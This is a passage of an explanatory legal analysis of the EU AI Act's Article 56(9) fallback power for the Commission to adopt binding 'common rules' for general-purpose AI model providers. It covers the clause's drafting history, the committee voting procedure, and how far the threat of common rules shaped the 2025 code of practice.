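# "Common rules" under Article 56(9) of the EU AI Act: the fallback if the code of practice failed

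## What Article 56(9) says and where it came from

Article 56(9) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is a fallback clause. The Act relies on a voluntary code of practice to turn its broad duties for developers of general-purpose AI models into concrete steps. If the drafters could not finish the code by 2 August 2025, or if it proved inadequate, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could write binding "common rules" on the same subjects. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, found it adequate on 1 August, and has not written common rules.

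General-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. The Act regulates the model's provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these providers, while the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises on how to apply the Act. A provider that signs all or part of the code of practice becomes a signatory and may use the code to demonstrate that it complies. The Commission would instead set common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform conditions for carrying out an EU law.

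### The obligations in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights that rightsholders have reserved, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model presents systemic risk. These terms were already in the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a compromise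 text that the Council of the European Union, where member-state governments negotiate EU laws, circulated in January 2024.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

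A provider told only to "assess and mitigate" risks has no list of them, no method, and no point at which a risk becomes acceptable. The code's Safety and Security chapter provides much of this. According to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapter lists default risks, among them chemical and biological threats, loss of control, cyber offences and harmful manipulation. Providers set their acceptance criteria beforehand and keep adding safeguards until the model meets them. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reported that some of the experts who drafted the code called it the first attempt to turn legal rules into more detailed guidelines for general-purpose AI.

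EU product law usually leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies. But standards are slow to develop, and the duties for new models were to apply from August 2025. The legislators therefore let providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". A code carries less weight than a standard because it creates no presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

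Article 56(9) deals with the possibility that the code of practice would fail. If the code had failed, the duties would still have applied on schedule, but providers would have had neither a standard nor a code to work from. The Commission would have had to enforce phrases like "assess and mitigate" without any agreement on what they require.

### The wording of the clause

Under paragraph 9 of the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, codes of practice "shall be ready at the latest by 2 May 2025", and the AI Office must take the necessary steps, including inviting providers to adhere. The Act attaches no sanction or new power to this date. The drafters missed it by more than two months, but missing it did not make the Commission any freer to write common rules.

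The Commission may step in if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, the date the duties began to apply to new models. The Act does not define "finalised", but on a plain reading the word refers to the text of the code, not its uptake. A finished code that no provider signed would not have met this condition, so if the code was also adequate, the Commission could have been left without power to act under Article 56(9).

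The Commission may also set common rules if the AI Office deems the code "not adequate following its assessment under paragraph 6". The test under paragraph 6 is whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. In the 2024 version of the Act, the AI Office and the AI Board make this assessment together, but paragraph 9 leaves the decisive judgment to the AI Office. The Act's definitions treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the same institution decides whether the code has failed and would write the replacement.

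The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has since amended paragraph 6 so that the Commission assesses the code in its own name, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Paragraph 9 keeps its 2024 wording in the amended EU AI Act's *Article 56*. The sentence is grammatically ambiguous about whether the August date also limits the inadequacy condition, and any use of the power today depends on the answer.

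Either condition alone allows the Commission to set common rules, but official summaries tend to mention only one. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, describes Article 56(9) as a power for cases where codes are not ready in time. The Council of the European Union's January 2024 summary mentioned only codes too weak to cover the obligations.

Under the clause, the Commission "may" adopt common rules, so it would not have had to do so even if a condition had been met. It could have let the drafters finish late, asked for a better code, or left each provider to show compliance by its own means. The clause also sets no deadline for adopting the rules.

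As for content, common rules are rules "for the implementation of the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". They spell out existing duties and are no vehicle for adding new ones. Other parts of the chapter on general-purpose models, such as the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, fall outside the clause. Within Articles 53 and 55, the rules would include the issues that Article 56(2) lists for the codes themselves:

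- how providers keep their documentation up to date as markets and technology change;
- how much detail the training-data summary needs;
- which systemic risks exist at Union level, of what type and nature, and where they come from;
- how providers assess and manage those risks, and document the work, in proportion to how severe and how probable the risks are.

The common rules deliberately have the same scope as the code, so that the Commission could settle whatever the drafters failed to settle. The last sentence of Article 56(9) requires the Commission to adopt the rules through the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft.

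### How the clause entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not specifically address general-purpose models. The Council's position of December 2022 added an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems, which had the Commission adjust the requirements and specify developers' duties through implementing acts. This resembled the later fallback, except that implementing acts were the ordinary route rather than a second choice. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 added an Article 28b, which put requirements for "foundation models", a term then used for much the same technology, directly into the law. Neither text contained codes of practice.

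Codes entered the text during the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they instead wanted a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets on their models. They called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report carried in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Sanctions would follow only after systematic breaches of the code and a proper analysis of the failures. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in comments to Euractiv (2023).

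Parliament's negotiators also had reservations about delegation. Three days before the paper circulated, co-rapporteur Brando Benifei said that moving the matter from the law into implementing acts might unblock the talks, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe.

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, with graded duties and codes of practice for models with systemic risk. The December deal stayed close to it. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the codes as complementing the legal rules, not replacing them. Agence Europe judged afterwards that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The codes probably came from the joint paper, since they were in neither legislator's position and appeared in the Commission's compromise one day after the paper did. This is an inference, because the trilogues left no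 public record and the three governments had asked for a code in place of legal duties.

The fallback was added to the draft Act after the codes of practice. In late November 2023, the Council's Spanish Presidency sent the member states a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Its Article E already contained much of what became Article 56, including a nearly identical list of issues for codes to cover and a power for the Commission to approve a code by implementing act. It had no deadline and no common rules. Instead, it would have legally required providers of systemic-risk models to "engage with the Commission" on drawing up codes, and adherence to an approved code would have given a presumption of conformity.

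By 26 January 2024, the negotiators had removed that duty and that reward from the text and added the common rules. The Presidency's summary of the deal does not explain the change or name anyone who asked for it, so there is not enough evidence to call the fallback a replacement for what they removed. But the incentive had clearly changed, because a provider could now ignore the drafting of the code without breaking any duty, at the risk that the Commission would write the rules.

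The clause was then Article 52e(9), and its wording was looser than today's. The version that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, preserved in the EU AI Act's *Article 52e* (2024), let the Commission act if a code "cannot be finalised" by "the time the Regulation becomes applicable". This deadline was ambiguous because the Act becomes applicable in stages. The provisions on general-purpose models were to apply 12 months after the Act entered into force and most of the rest after 24, so the deadline could have been August 2025 or August 2026. If it was the later date, providers could have spent a year under the duties of Articles 53 and 55 with no code before the Commission could act on the delay.

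The final text removed the doubt by naming 2 August 2025. It also put the 2 May deadline at the start of the paragraph and added the examination procedure, which draft Article 52e(9) had not mentioned. A similar clause on codes for labelling AI-generated content, now in Article 50(7), had specified that procedure from the start. That clause has only the inadequacy condition and no date.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 117* keeps the older phrase, tying the fallback to the time "this Regulation becomes applicable". It also presents common rules as the alternative to another implementing act, by which the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the fixed date in Article 56(9) governs.

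## How common rules would be made and what force they would have

The Act takes the procedure for common rules from an older law. Article 98(2), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee procedure*, applies Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which governs how member states control the Commission when it adopts implementing acts.

### The committee and its vote

The Commission submits its draft to a committee of member-state representatives, which a Commission official chairs without voting. This committee is legally separate from the AI Board. At least 14 days must normally pass between submission and the meeting. Until the committee delivers its opinion, members can suggest amendments and the chair can present new versions. The chair must look for the solution with the widest support. In justified cases, the chair can collect votes in writing instead of holding a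 meeting. A state that stays silent then counts as agreeing, but any state can ask for a meeting.

The committee decides by qualified majority, the voting rule that governments use in the Council. At least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) must vote the same way, and those states must together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

If a qualified majority supports the draft, the committee's opinion is positive and the Commission "shall adopt" it. The Commission does not have to propose common rules, but on the wording of the 2011 regulation it cannot drop a draft that the committee has approved.

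If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the opinion is negative and the Commission must not adopt it.

Often neither side has a qualified majority, and the committee then delivers no opinion. The Commission may still adopt the draft unless the act concerns certain sensitive subjects (including the protection of human health or safety), the parent law forbids adoption without an opinion, or a simple majority of the committee's members (14 states) opposes the draft. The second exception does not apply here, because Article 98 of the AI Act contains no such prohibition.

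If the committee gives a negative opinion or an exception applies, the Commission can bring an amended version back to the same committee within two months or take the draft to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee, also made up of member-state representatives, votes by the same majority and has two months from the referral to give its opinion. The exceptions no longer apply at this stage, so only a qualified majority against the draft blocks it.

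The Commission could not fast-track common rules. The 2011 regulation lets it adopt urgent measures before any vote only if the parent law provides for this, and the AI Act does not do so for common rules. Another emergency route covers only agricultural markets and the EU's own financial interests. If drafting of the code had failed in late July 2025, providers would probably have been subject to the new duties for weeks or months before any common rules were in place.

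The European Parliament has no vote on common rules. It receives the drafts when the committee does, and either Parliament or the Council can object that a draft exceeds the powers granted by the Act. The Commission must then review the draft and explain whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it. Parliament has far more control over delegated acts, which the Commission uses to amend or supplement parts of the Act. Under Article 97 of the Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, these take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months.

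### Could France, Germany and Italy block a draft?

The governments of Germany, France and Italy make a good test because they opposed binding rules during the negotiations on the Act. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which sets the population figures for votes in 2026, gives Germany 18.47% of the EU's population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%, for a total of 46.84%.

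Suppose the other 24 states vote for the draft. They easily pass the 55% threshold for states, but they hold only 53.16% of the population, or about 240 million people. The population threshold is almost 294 million. If these were the only conditions, the draft would lack a qualified majority.

But France, Germany and Italy could not block a draft alone, because the Treaty on European Union also requires a blocking minority to include at least four states. If only three withhold support, the Treaty treats the qualified majority as reached, so the opinion would be positive and the Commission would have to adopt the rules.

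If any fourth state joined the three in not supporting the draft, even Malta with 0.13% of the population, the committee would deliver no opinion, although 23 states supported the draft. The Commission could still adopt it. The four would need ten more states on their side to force the draft into the appeal committee by numbers. Stopping the rules for good would normally take a qualified majority against them in that committee. With Spain and Poland, the three would hold 65.99% of the population, but the five would still need another ten states to reach the required 15.

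The formal procedure favours the Commission once it has decided to act. But the Commission would probably hesitate to impose rules on the three largest member states, and the chair must seek wide support, which gives those states room to bargain over the text.

### Does the health and safety exception cover systemic risk?

The exception for human health or safety matters only when the committee delivers no opinion, as in the four-state example. The 2011 regulation does not define when an act "concerns" the protection of health or safety.

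There is a good case that rules under Article 55 would concern the protection of human health or safety. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health and safety, and the code's default risks include chemical and biological threats. Rules on how to keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, would be meant to protect human life.

The wording of the 2011 regulation gives some reason to read the exception narrowly. Its list of subjects that normally call for the examination procedure includes both "the environment, security and safety" and the protection of health or safety, but the exception mentions only the second. Rules on cyber offences, or on protecting a model from theft, might therefore count as security measures and fall outside the exception. A very broad reading would also extend the exception to almost every implementing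 act under the AI Act, because the whole Act aims to protect health and safety, among other things. If the legislators had wanted that, they could have put a general ban on adoption without an opinion into Article 98.

So the exception probably covers at least some rules on systemic risk, but not rules on documentation, copyright or training-data summaries. Because the exception applies to an act as a whole, the Commission would have a reason to adopt separate acts for Article 53 and Article 55. Article 56(9) allows this, since it uses the plural "implementing acts".

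In practice the exception would mainly cause delay. Referral and the appeal committee's opinion could together take about three months. The same four states could again prevent an opinion, but the Commission could then adopt the rules anyway. However, a recital of Regulation 182/2011 commits the Commission to avoid going against a predominant view in the appeal committee "as far as possible" in particularly sensitive sectors, such as consumer health and food safety. A group of governments could argue that dangerous AI models also count as a sensitive sector.

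### What the rules could require

Common rules would bind every provider with obligations under Article 53 or 55, including those that took no part in drafting the code. The Commission would probably adopt them as an implementing regulation, which is the usual form for general rules and applies directly in every member state.

An implementing act cannot amend the law or add to it, so common rules could only make existing duties more precise. For example, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and common rules could set a deadline in days.

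It is harder to say whether common rules could require providers to have their models evaluated by outsiders. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a March 2025 article on ai-regulation.com, describes an ongoing dispute over whether the Act's obligations include external assessments. A code can include them either way, because a provider that objects can decline to sign. Common rules could require them only if Article 55 already covers them, so the Commission would have had to decide whether it does and defend that decision in court if challenged.

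Some changes need a delegated act instead, including changes to the computing threshold for systemic risk and to the annexes that list what a model's documentation must contain.

The Act sets no separate fine for breaking common rules. To fine a provider for breaking them, the Commission would have to show that it had infringed Article 53 or 55, as specified by the rules. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

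The Act also does not specify what a provider would prove by following the common rules, and it attaches no presumption of conformity to them. The Commission would find it hard to fine a provider for doing what the Commission's own rules prescribed, but a provider could follow every rule and still fail to deal with a serious risk that the rules did not cover.

It is also unclear what would happen to a failed code. The Commission's common rules might replace it, and Recital 117 supports this reading by presenting common rules as the alternative to approving a code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that if a code exists but is inadequate, the rules would instead stand alongside it and serve as "authoritative guidance for all providers".

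If nobody finishes a code, the common rules would plainly fill a void, since there would be no code for them to coexist with. If a code is finished but inadequate, coexistence fits the text better, because Article 56 has no mechanism for withdrawing a code. Companies could go on following it. But a recital of Regulation 2026/1744 says that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", so following an inadequate code would do little to demonstrate compliance. It might still help a signatory facing a fine, since the Commission must take account of commitments made in codes when it sets the amount. "Guidance" is too weak a word for common rules, because they would be adopted by implementing act, which is binding, and the Commission can already issue non-binding guidelines under Article 96.

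### How common rules differ from the other instruments

Four other instruments can also turn the obligations of Articles 53 and 55 into detailed requirements, or could until July 2026.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What following it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules | The Commission, subject to a committee vote | Every provider with duties under Articles 53 or 55 | The Act does not say; strong evidence in practice |
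| Code found adequate | In 2025, independent experts, with input from providers and others | No one by law; signatories commit themselves | Helps to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Code with general validity (possible until July 2026) | The same authors; the Commission approves the text, subject to a committee vote | Disputed, possibly every provider | At least as much as an adequate code |
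| Common specifications | The Commission, subject to a committee vote | No one strictly; providers that depart from them must justify an equivalent solution | Presumption of conformity |
| Harmonised standard | European standardisation bodies, at the Commission's request | No one | Presumption of conformity |

Common specifications are the easiest to confuse with common rules, because the Commission writes both and both go through the same committee procedure. But common specifications are a fallback for missing standards, and to adopt them the Commission must meet conditions that do not apply to common rules. It must first have asked a European standardisation body to write a standard, according to Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications*. The European Commission's *Article 41* adds that there must be no suitable standard available or expected within a reasonable period, and that the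 Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum on the draft.

This difference mattered in 2025 because the Commission's 2023 request for AI standards had left out general-purpose models, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out. There was therefore no failed request on which to base common specifications. If the code had failed, the Commission could have set detailed, binding requirements straight away only through common rules.

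Common specifications also leave providers more freedom than common rules do. Under Article 41(5), reproduced by DATUREX, a provider may depart from common specifications if it can justify that its own solution complies "to a level at least equivalent". Article 56(9) has no such option for common rules. Oddly, providers get a presumption of conformity for following common specifications, which are optional, but not for following common rules, which are mandatory.

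General validity would have come closest to common rules if it made a code binding on everyone, but the Act never defined its effect. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares it to German labour law, where the state can extend a sectoral agreement to employers who never signed it. The article finds this reading more consistent with common rules, which also apply to everyone. It accepts that a narrower reading is defensible, based on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, where general validity extends a code's territorial reach. Even on the broad reading, the Commission would have approved a text written by others, whereas with common rules it decides the content itself, within the limits of Articles 53 and 55 and the committee's vote.

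### Two hard cases

If the drafters of a code agreed on documentation and copyright but not on systemic risk, the code would cover Article 53 but not Article 55. The adequacy assessment covers both articles, so on a strict reading the whole code would fail. The Commission could then write common rules for both articles, including the part the drafters had completed.

Other parts of the Act suggest a narrower response. Paragraph 7 of *Article 56 Codes of practice* allows providers of models without systemic risk to limit their adherence to the Article 53 obligations, so the missing half of the code would not affect them. Article 53's own paragraph on relying on codes refers only to that article's obligations. The Commission has also treated the 2025 code as divisible, accepting xAI's signature of the Safety and Security chapter alone. The most sensible course would be to find the code inadequate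 only for Article 55 and limit common rules to that article. A provider of a systemic-risk model would then use the code for its documentation and copyright duties and follow the Commission's rules on risk. But the Act does not expressly provide for a partial finding, and a provider relying on the remaining half would want the Commission to confirm in writing that it still counted.

Common rules would stay in force even if a harmonised standard on the same obligations were published later, because Article 56(9) contains neither an end date nor a duty to repeal them. By contrast, providers can rely on a code only until such a standard is published, and the Commission must repeal common specifications to the extent that a new standard overlaps with them.

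A provider could then follow the standard, be presumed to comply with Article 55, and still break a common rule that spells out what that article requires. The common rule should prevail, because it is binding, while the standard is voluntary and the authorities can rebut the presumption. But the Commission would have created the conflict itself, since a standard creates the presumption only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission could avoid this by amending or repealing the common rules before publishing the reference, which would require another draft and another committee vote.

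## How far the fallback put pressure on the drafting of the code

Common rules could have influenced the code of practice without being written, because everyone involved knew the Commission could write them if the code failed. There is limited evidence that they did. The fallback probably gave the drafters a firmer deadline, but little suggests that it persuaded companies to accept provisions they disliked, and it does not explain why they signed the code.

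### The leverage argument

Alexander Peukert, a German law professor, likens common rules to a "sword of Damocles" hanging over the drafting of any code. His argument rests on three premises:

- The Commission could write rules if the code failed.
- Those rules might burden providers more than a code they had helped to write.
- Providers believed that the Commission would use its power.

If all three premises hold, providers had a good reason to take part in the drafting and to accept a text they had reservations about. The first premise follows from the wording of the Act, but the other two depend on what the Commission would have done and what companies expected.

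Peukert takes the code's completion just before the duties began to apply as proof that the Act sets the right incentives. He co-chaired the working group that drafted the copyright rules, so he knew the process first-hand but also has a stake in how people judge it.

Political scientists call this kind of pressure the "shadow of hierarchy". Companies are more willing to regulate themselves when a government can credibly threaten to legislate if they don't. Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl examined this idea in 2008.

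The code fits this model imperfectly because thirteen independent experts wrote it, and they did not need the companies' agreement. According to Peukert, they adopted some rules that many stakeholders, perhaps most, rejected. A provider could lobby, complain or walk out, but it could not stop the experts from finishing. So providers had little control over whether the Commission would gain the power to write common rules.

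### The drafting, from September 2024 to August 2025

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. When the first draft came out, the European Commission expected to present the final text in May 2025. By the end of the drafting, the experts had reviewed more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops, according to the Commission.

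The drafts did not move steadily in the companies' favour. Laura Caroli, a former European Parliament adviser, writes in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that, compared with the first draft, the second limited the cases in which providers would need outside assessors before releasing a model, as industry had sought. But it also asked providers to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) report in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that none of the first three drafts satisfied stakeholders.

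The 2 May deadline passed without a code. On 30 June, 33 European startup founders and investors called the code "incomplete" in an open letter. On 3 July, the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes both letters. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* reports that Google, Meta and several EU governments also wanted a delay, partly because there was no code yet.

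These companies used the missing code as an argument for postponing the law, which suggests that they did not fear common rules. Fear of such rules would have given them a reason to want the code finished quickly. This evidence is not conclusive, because a pause would also have removed the immediate need for common rules.

In early July, the Commission still wanted the text of the code finished by the August deadline, but it was flexible about when companies would have to follow it. On 3 July, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Board was discussing when to implement the code, "with the end of 2025 being considered". Caroli and Uuk understood the later date to mean that signatories would get time to put their commitments into practice. Reuters also reported that the Commission planned to present the code within days, and participants saw an overview of the final text at the closing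 plenary on 3 July.

The Commission published the code on 10 July, 69 days after the May deadline and 23 days before the August one. Kroet's *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* reported that it was still unclear at the time whether the adequacy assessment would be ready in time. On 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board published their assessments, both of which found the code adequate. The Commission's announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, calls the code "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance. Twenty-six companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Aleph Alpha and Mistral from Europe.

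The drafters missed the earlier deadline, which had no consequences, but met the 2 August deadline, after which the fallback became available. The leverage argument would predict this. However, the duties also took effect on 2 August, and finishing later would have left providers without the guidance the code was meant to give them. The timing alone therefore cannot show whether the fallback or the duties mattered.

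### Public mentions of the clause

No Commission official or company appears to have publicly invoked Article 56(9) to put pressure on the drafting. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a Q&A issued after the first draft, explains the code's timetable and legal effects but not what would happen if the code failed. The Commission's Q&A on the final code does not mention common rules either.

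The law firm Slaughter and May described the clause to clients in a note on the code's third draft. EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, a guide for general readers, also mentioned it, but neither used it as a warning.

In early 2025, Caroli used the fallback as a warning to the drafters. She told them that a code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy, that companies could decline to use the code, and that the AI Office could set the rules itself if no code was ready by August. She saw the last two points as signs of how fragile the process was. A failed code would hurt the AI Act's credibility, so the drafters had good reason to keep companies' support.

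The closest thing to a public threat against companies came from Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote on 30 June, ten days before the code came out, that the Commission would "have to" propose alternative rules if Big Tech did not adhere to the code or if the Commission did not give it general validity. This overstates the clause, which creates no such duty and makes neither event a condition for common rules. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an advocacy group, so neither could speak for the Commission.

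In March 2025, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) called for a stricter code in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. They had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Council, and they objected that the draft made it voluntary for providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They asked Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary. A formal rejection would have opened the way to common rules, but the letter does not mention them.

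Groups representing authors, performers and publishers went further in their *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), arguing that the third draft failed the Act's "adequacy requirement" and that having no code would be better. They did not ask for common rules in its place. The fallback hardly threatened them, since the Commission might have written stronger copyright rules than the experts had.

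Someone could still have used the clause in private, despite the public silence. In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), the journalist Luca Bertuzzi says in an interview that the Commission offered providers a grace period in private meetings and admitted it only after press reports. Officials could have mentioned common rules in the same meetings, but Bertuzzi did not bring them up in his detailed description of how the Commission was trying to win companies over.

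### Would the Commission have acted?

One objection to the leverage argument is that the Commission "may" write common rules under the EU AI Act but does not have to. This weakens the threat without removing it, since companies often act on risks that are far from certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider rates the burden of the code at 10, of common rules at 16, and of the bare legal duties at 6. It should prefer the code to no code if it thinks the chance of common rules is above 40%.

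Time was also short, since the Commission could hardly have had common rules ready by 2 August if the code had collapsed in July. But it could have adopted them later, and because it could not fine providers until August 2026, it would have had a year to write them before enforcement began.

The Commission may not have had the staff to write common rules. In July 2025, Bertuzzi said that it had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit and had not found a lead scientist. Yet it did write some detailed requirements itself. The Act lists the level of detail in the training-data summary among the issues for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template for this summary in-house, and every provider must use it. This shows that the Commission was willing to write binding detail when it had to. However, the template was much easier to write than rules on systemic risk, and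 the Act already required the AI Office to provide one.

A more serious problem for the argument is that the political mood gave companies reason to doubt the Commission would respond to a failed code with heavy rules of its own. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. After the EU and the US reached a trade deal that summer, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on the EU's "attack on our tech companies", according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The Commission's priorities had also changed. Its April 2025 action plan for AI promised to cut red tape, and by July it was considering a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

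Providers also had reason to think that common rules might be lighter than the code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the final code imposed "a disproportionate burden" on providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Meta said the code went far beyond the scope of the Act. If Meta was right, common rules would have left out whatever went beyond the Act, because they can only spell out existing duties.

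Still, providers had one good reason to prefer a code even to common rules with the same content, because a provider can refuse to sign a code. The premise that common rules would be more burdensome is strongest on this point and much weaker as a prediction of how strict the rules would have been.

A determined Commission could have used the fallback, but providers had little reason to expect it to do so aggressively. The third premise, that providers believed the Commission would act, is therefore the weakest of the three.

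### Other reasons to sign

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden", because the Commission would focus on whether they kept to the code. In the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Signing could also reduce a later fine.

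Providers that did not sign could expect more requests for information. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that showing compliance by other means takes extensive effort. Ema Prović, who worked at the AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, expected closer scrutiny to make the code the practical choice for most providers (*From Code to Compliance*, 2025). Bertuzzi said that the Commission was sorting companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" and that refusing to sign meant "putting a target on your back".

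These incentives explain the signatures better than the fallback does. A company that refused to sign would forgo the benefits but would not make common rules more likely, because the clause depends on the code's text, not on who signs it.

The fallback could still have mattered earlier by drawing companies into the drafting, but they had enough reason to take part without it. The code would show how the Commission was likely to interpret the Act, so even a company that never planned to sign had an interest in its content. Taking part also gave companies influence. Providers had privileged access, including workshops closed to other participants, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent".

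### Meta and xAI

Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign the code, and confirmed this in July. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," said Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met its transparency and copyright duties.

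Neither decision allowed the Commission to write common rules. Once the experts had finished an adequate code, no provider faced common rules, even if it had rejected the code. Meta could therefore refuse to sign and be as safe from common rules as the competitors that signed.

A company that feared common rules could still have refused to sign the code, as Meta did, if it expected the experts to finish it. Meta's refusal therefore does not show that it thought the fallback was an empty threat, but it does show that the clause gave individual companies no reason to sign.

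General validity would have been a better threat against companies that refused to sign, at least if it had made the code binding on everyone, which was disputed. Nemitz and Oueslati made the same point, arguing that the Commission could adopt the code, perhaps in a stricter version, without the companies' signatures. The Commission never used this power.

In practice, companies could also apply pressure by threatening not to sign the code. Slaughter and May noted in March 2025 that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. The Commission wanted their signatures to show that the AI Act did not stand in the way of innovation, so the companies could ask for changes in return. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that providers were using this tactic to dilute the code. According to Jahangir, a group of members of the European Parliament also objected to late changes that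 removed public transparency measures and weakened the provisions on assessing and mitigating risks.

The companies did not get everything they wanted. Bertuzzi found model providers "really not happy" with the final text, and rightsholders were unhappy too. But the public record contains clearer evidence of pressure from the threat not to sign than from the threat of common rules.

### Pressure on the drafters and the AI Office

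The fallback more plausibly put pressure on the experts, because finishing the code was in their power. If they missed the August deadline, the Commission could replace their months of unpaid work with its own text. Caroli and Uuk report that in the last two months the experts and the AI Office worked "relentlessly" to address industry's concerns. This is consistent with pressure from the fallback, but the start of the duties could have had the same effect.

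The fallback could put pressure on the AI Office, even though the power belonged to the Commission, of which the Office is a part, because using it would have burdened the Commission. The Commission would have had to write the rules with few specialists, get them past the member states and possibly defend them in court. It would also have had to answer to the US government and to companies for every line, whereas it could share responsibility for a code written by independent experts.

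The AI Office therefore had a strong interest in getting the code finished and in finding it adequate. This is a weakness in the design of Article 56(9), because the institution that judges the code must also deal with the consequences if the code fails. If the AI Office did not want to write common rules, it might have accepted a code with serious gaps.

The formal assessment took only 22 days, but the AI Office could raise objections long before it began, because it had chosen the experts, worked with them throughout and given them legal advice. The speed therefore does not prove that the assessment was lenient. Peukert himself thinks that the text published on 10 July already reflected the red lines of all the main participants, because the signatures and the assessments could not otherwise have followed within three weeks.

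If the AI Office ever used the prospect of common rules to get its way, it probably did so in those earlier exchanges with the experts. All the chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

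## Whether the power can still be used after August 2025

The 2026 amendment kept the Commission's power to set common rules, but the Commission may no longer be able to use it. The sentence of Article 56(9) that creates the power, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, begins "If, by 2 August 2025, a code of practice cannot be finalised" and then adds a second condition, "or if the AI Office deems it is not adequate".

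The first condition, that the code could not be finished by August 2025, can no longer arise, because the experts finished it in July 2025. The dispute is over whether the date also limits the second condition, that the code is found inadequate. On a narrow reading, the date limits both conditions, so the power lapsed when it passed with an adequate code in place. On a broad reading, the date applies only to finishing the code, and the Commission could still write common rules if it found a code inadequate.

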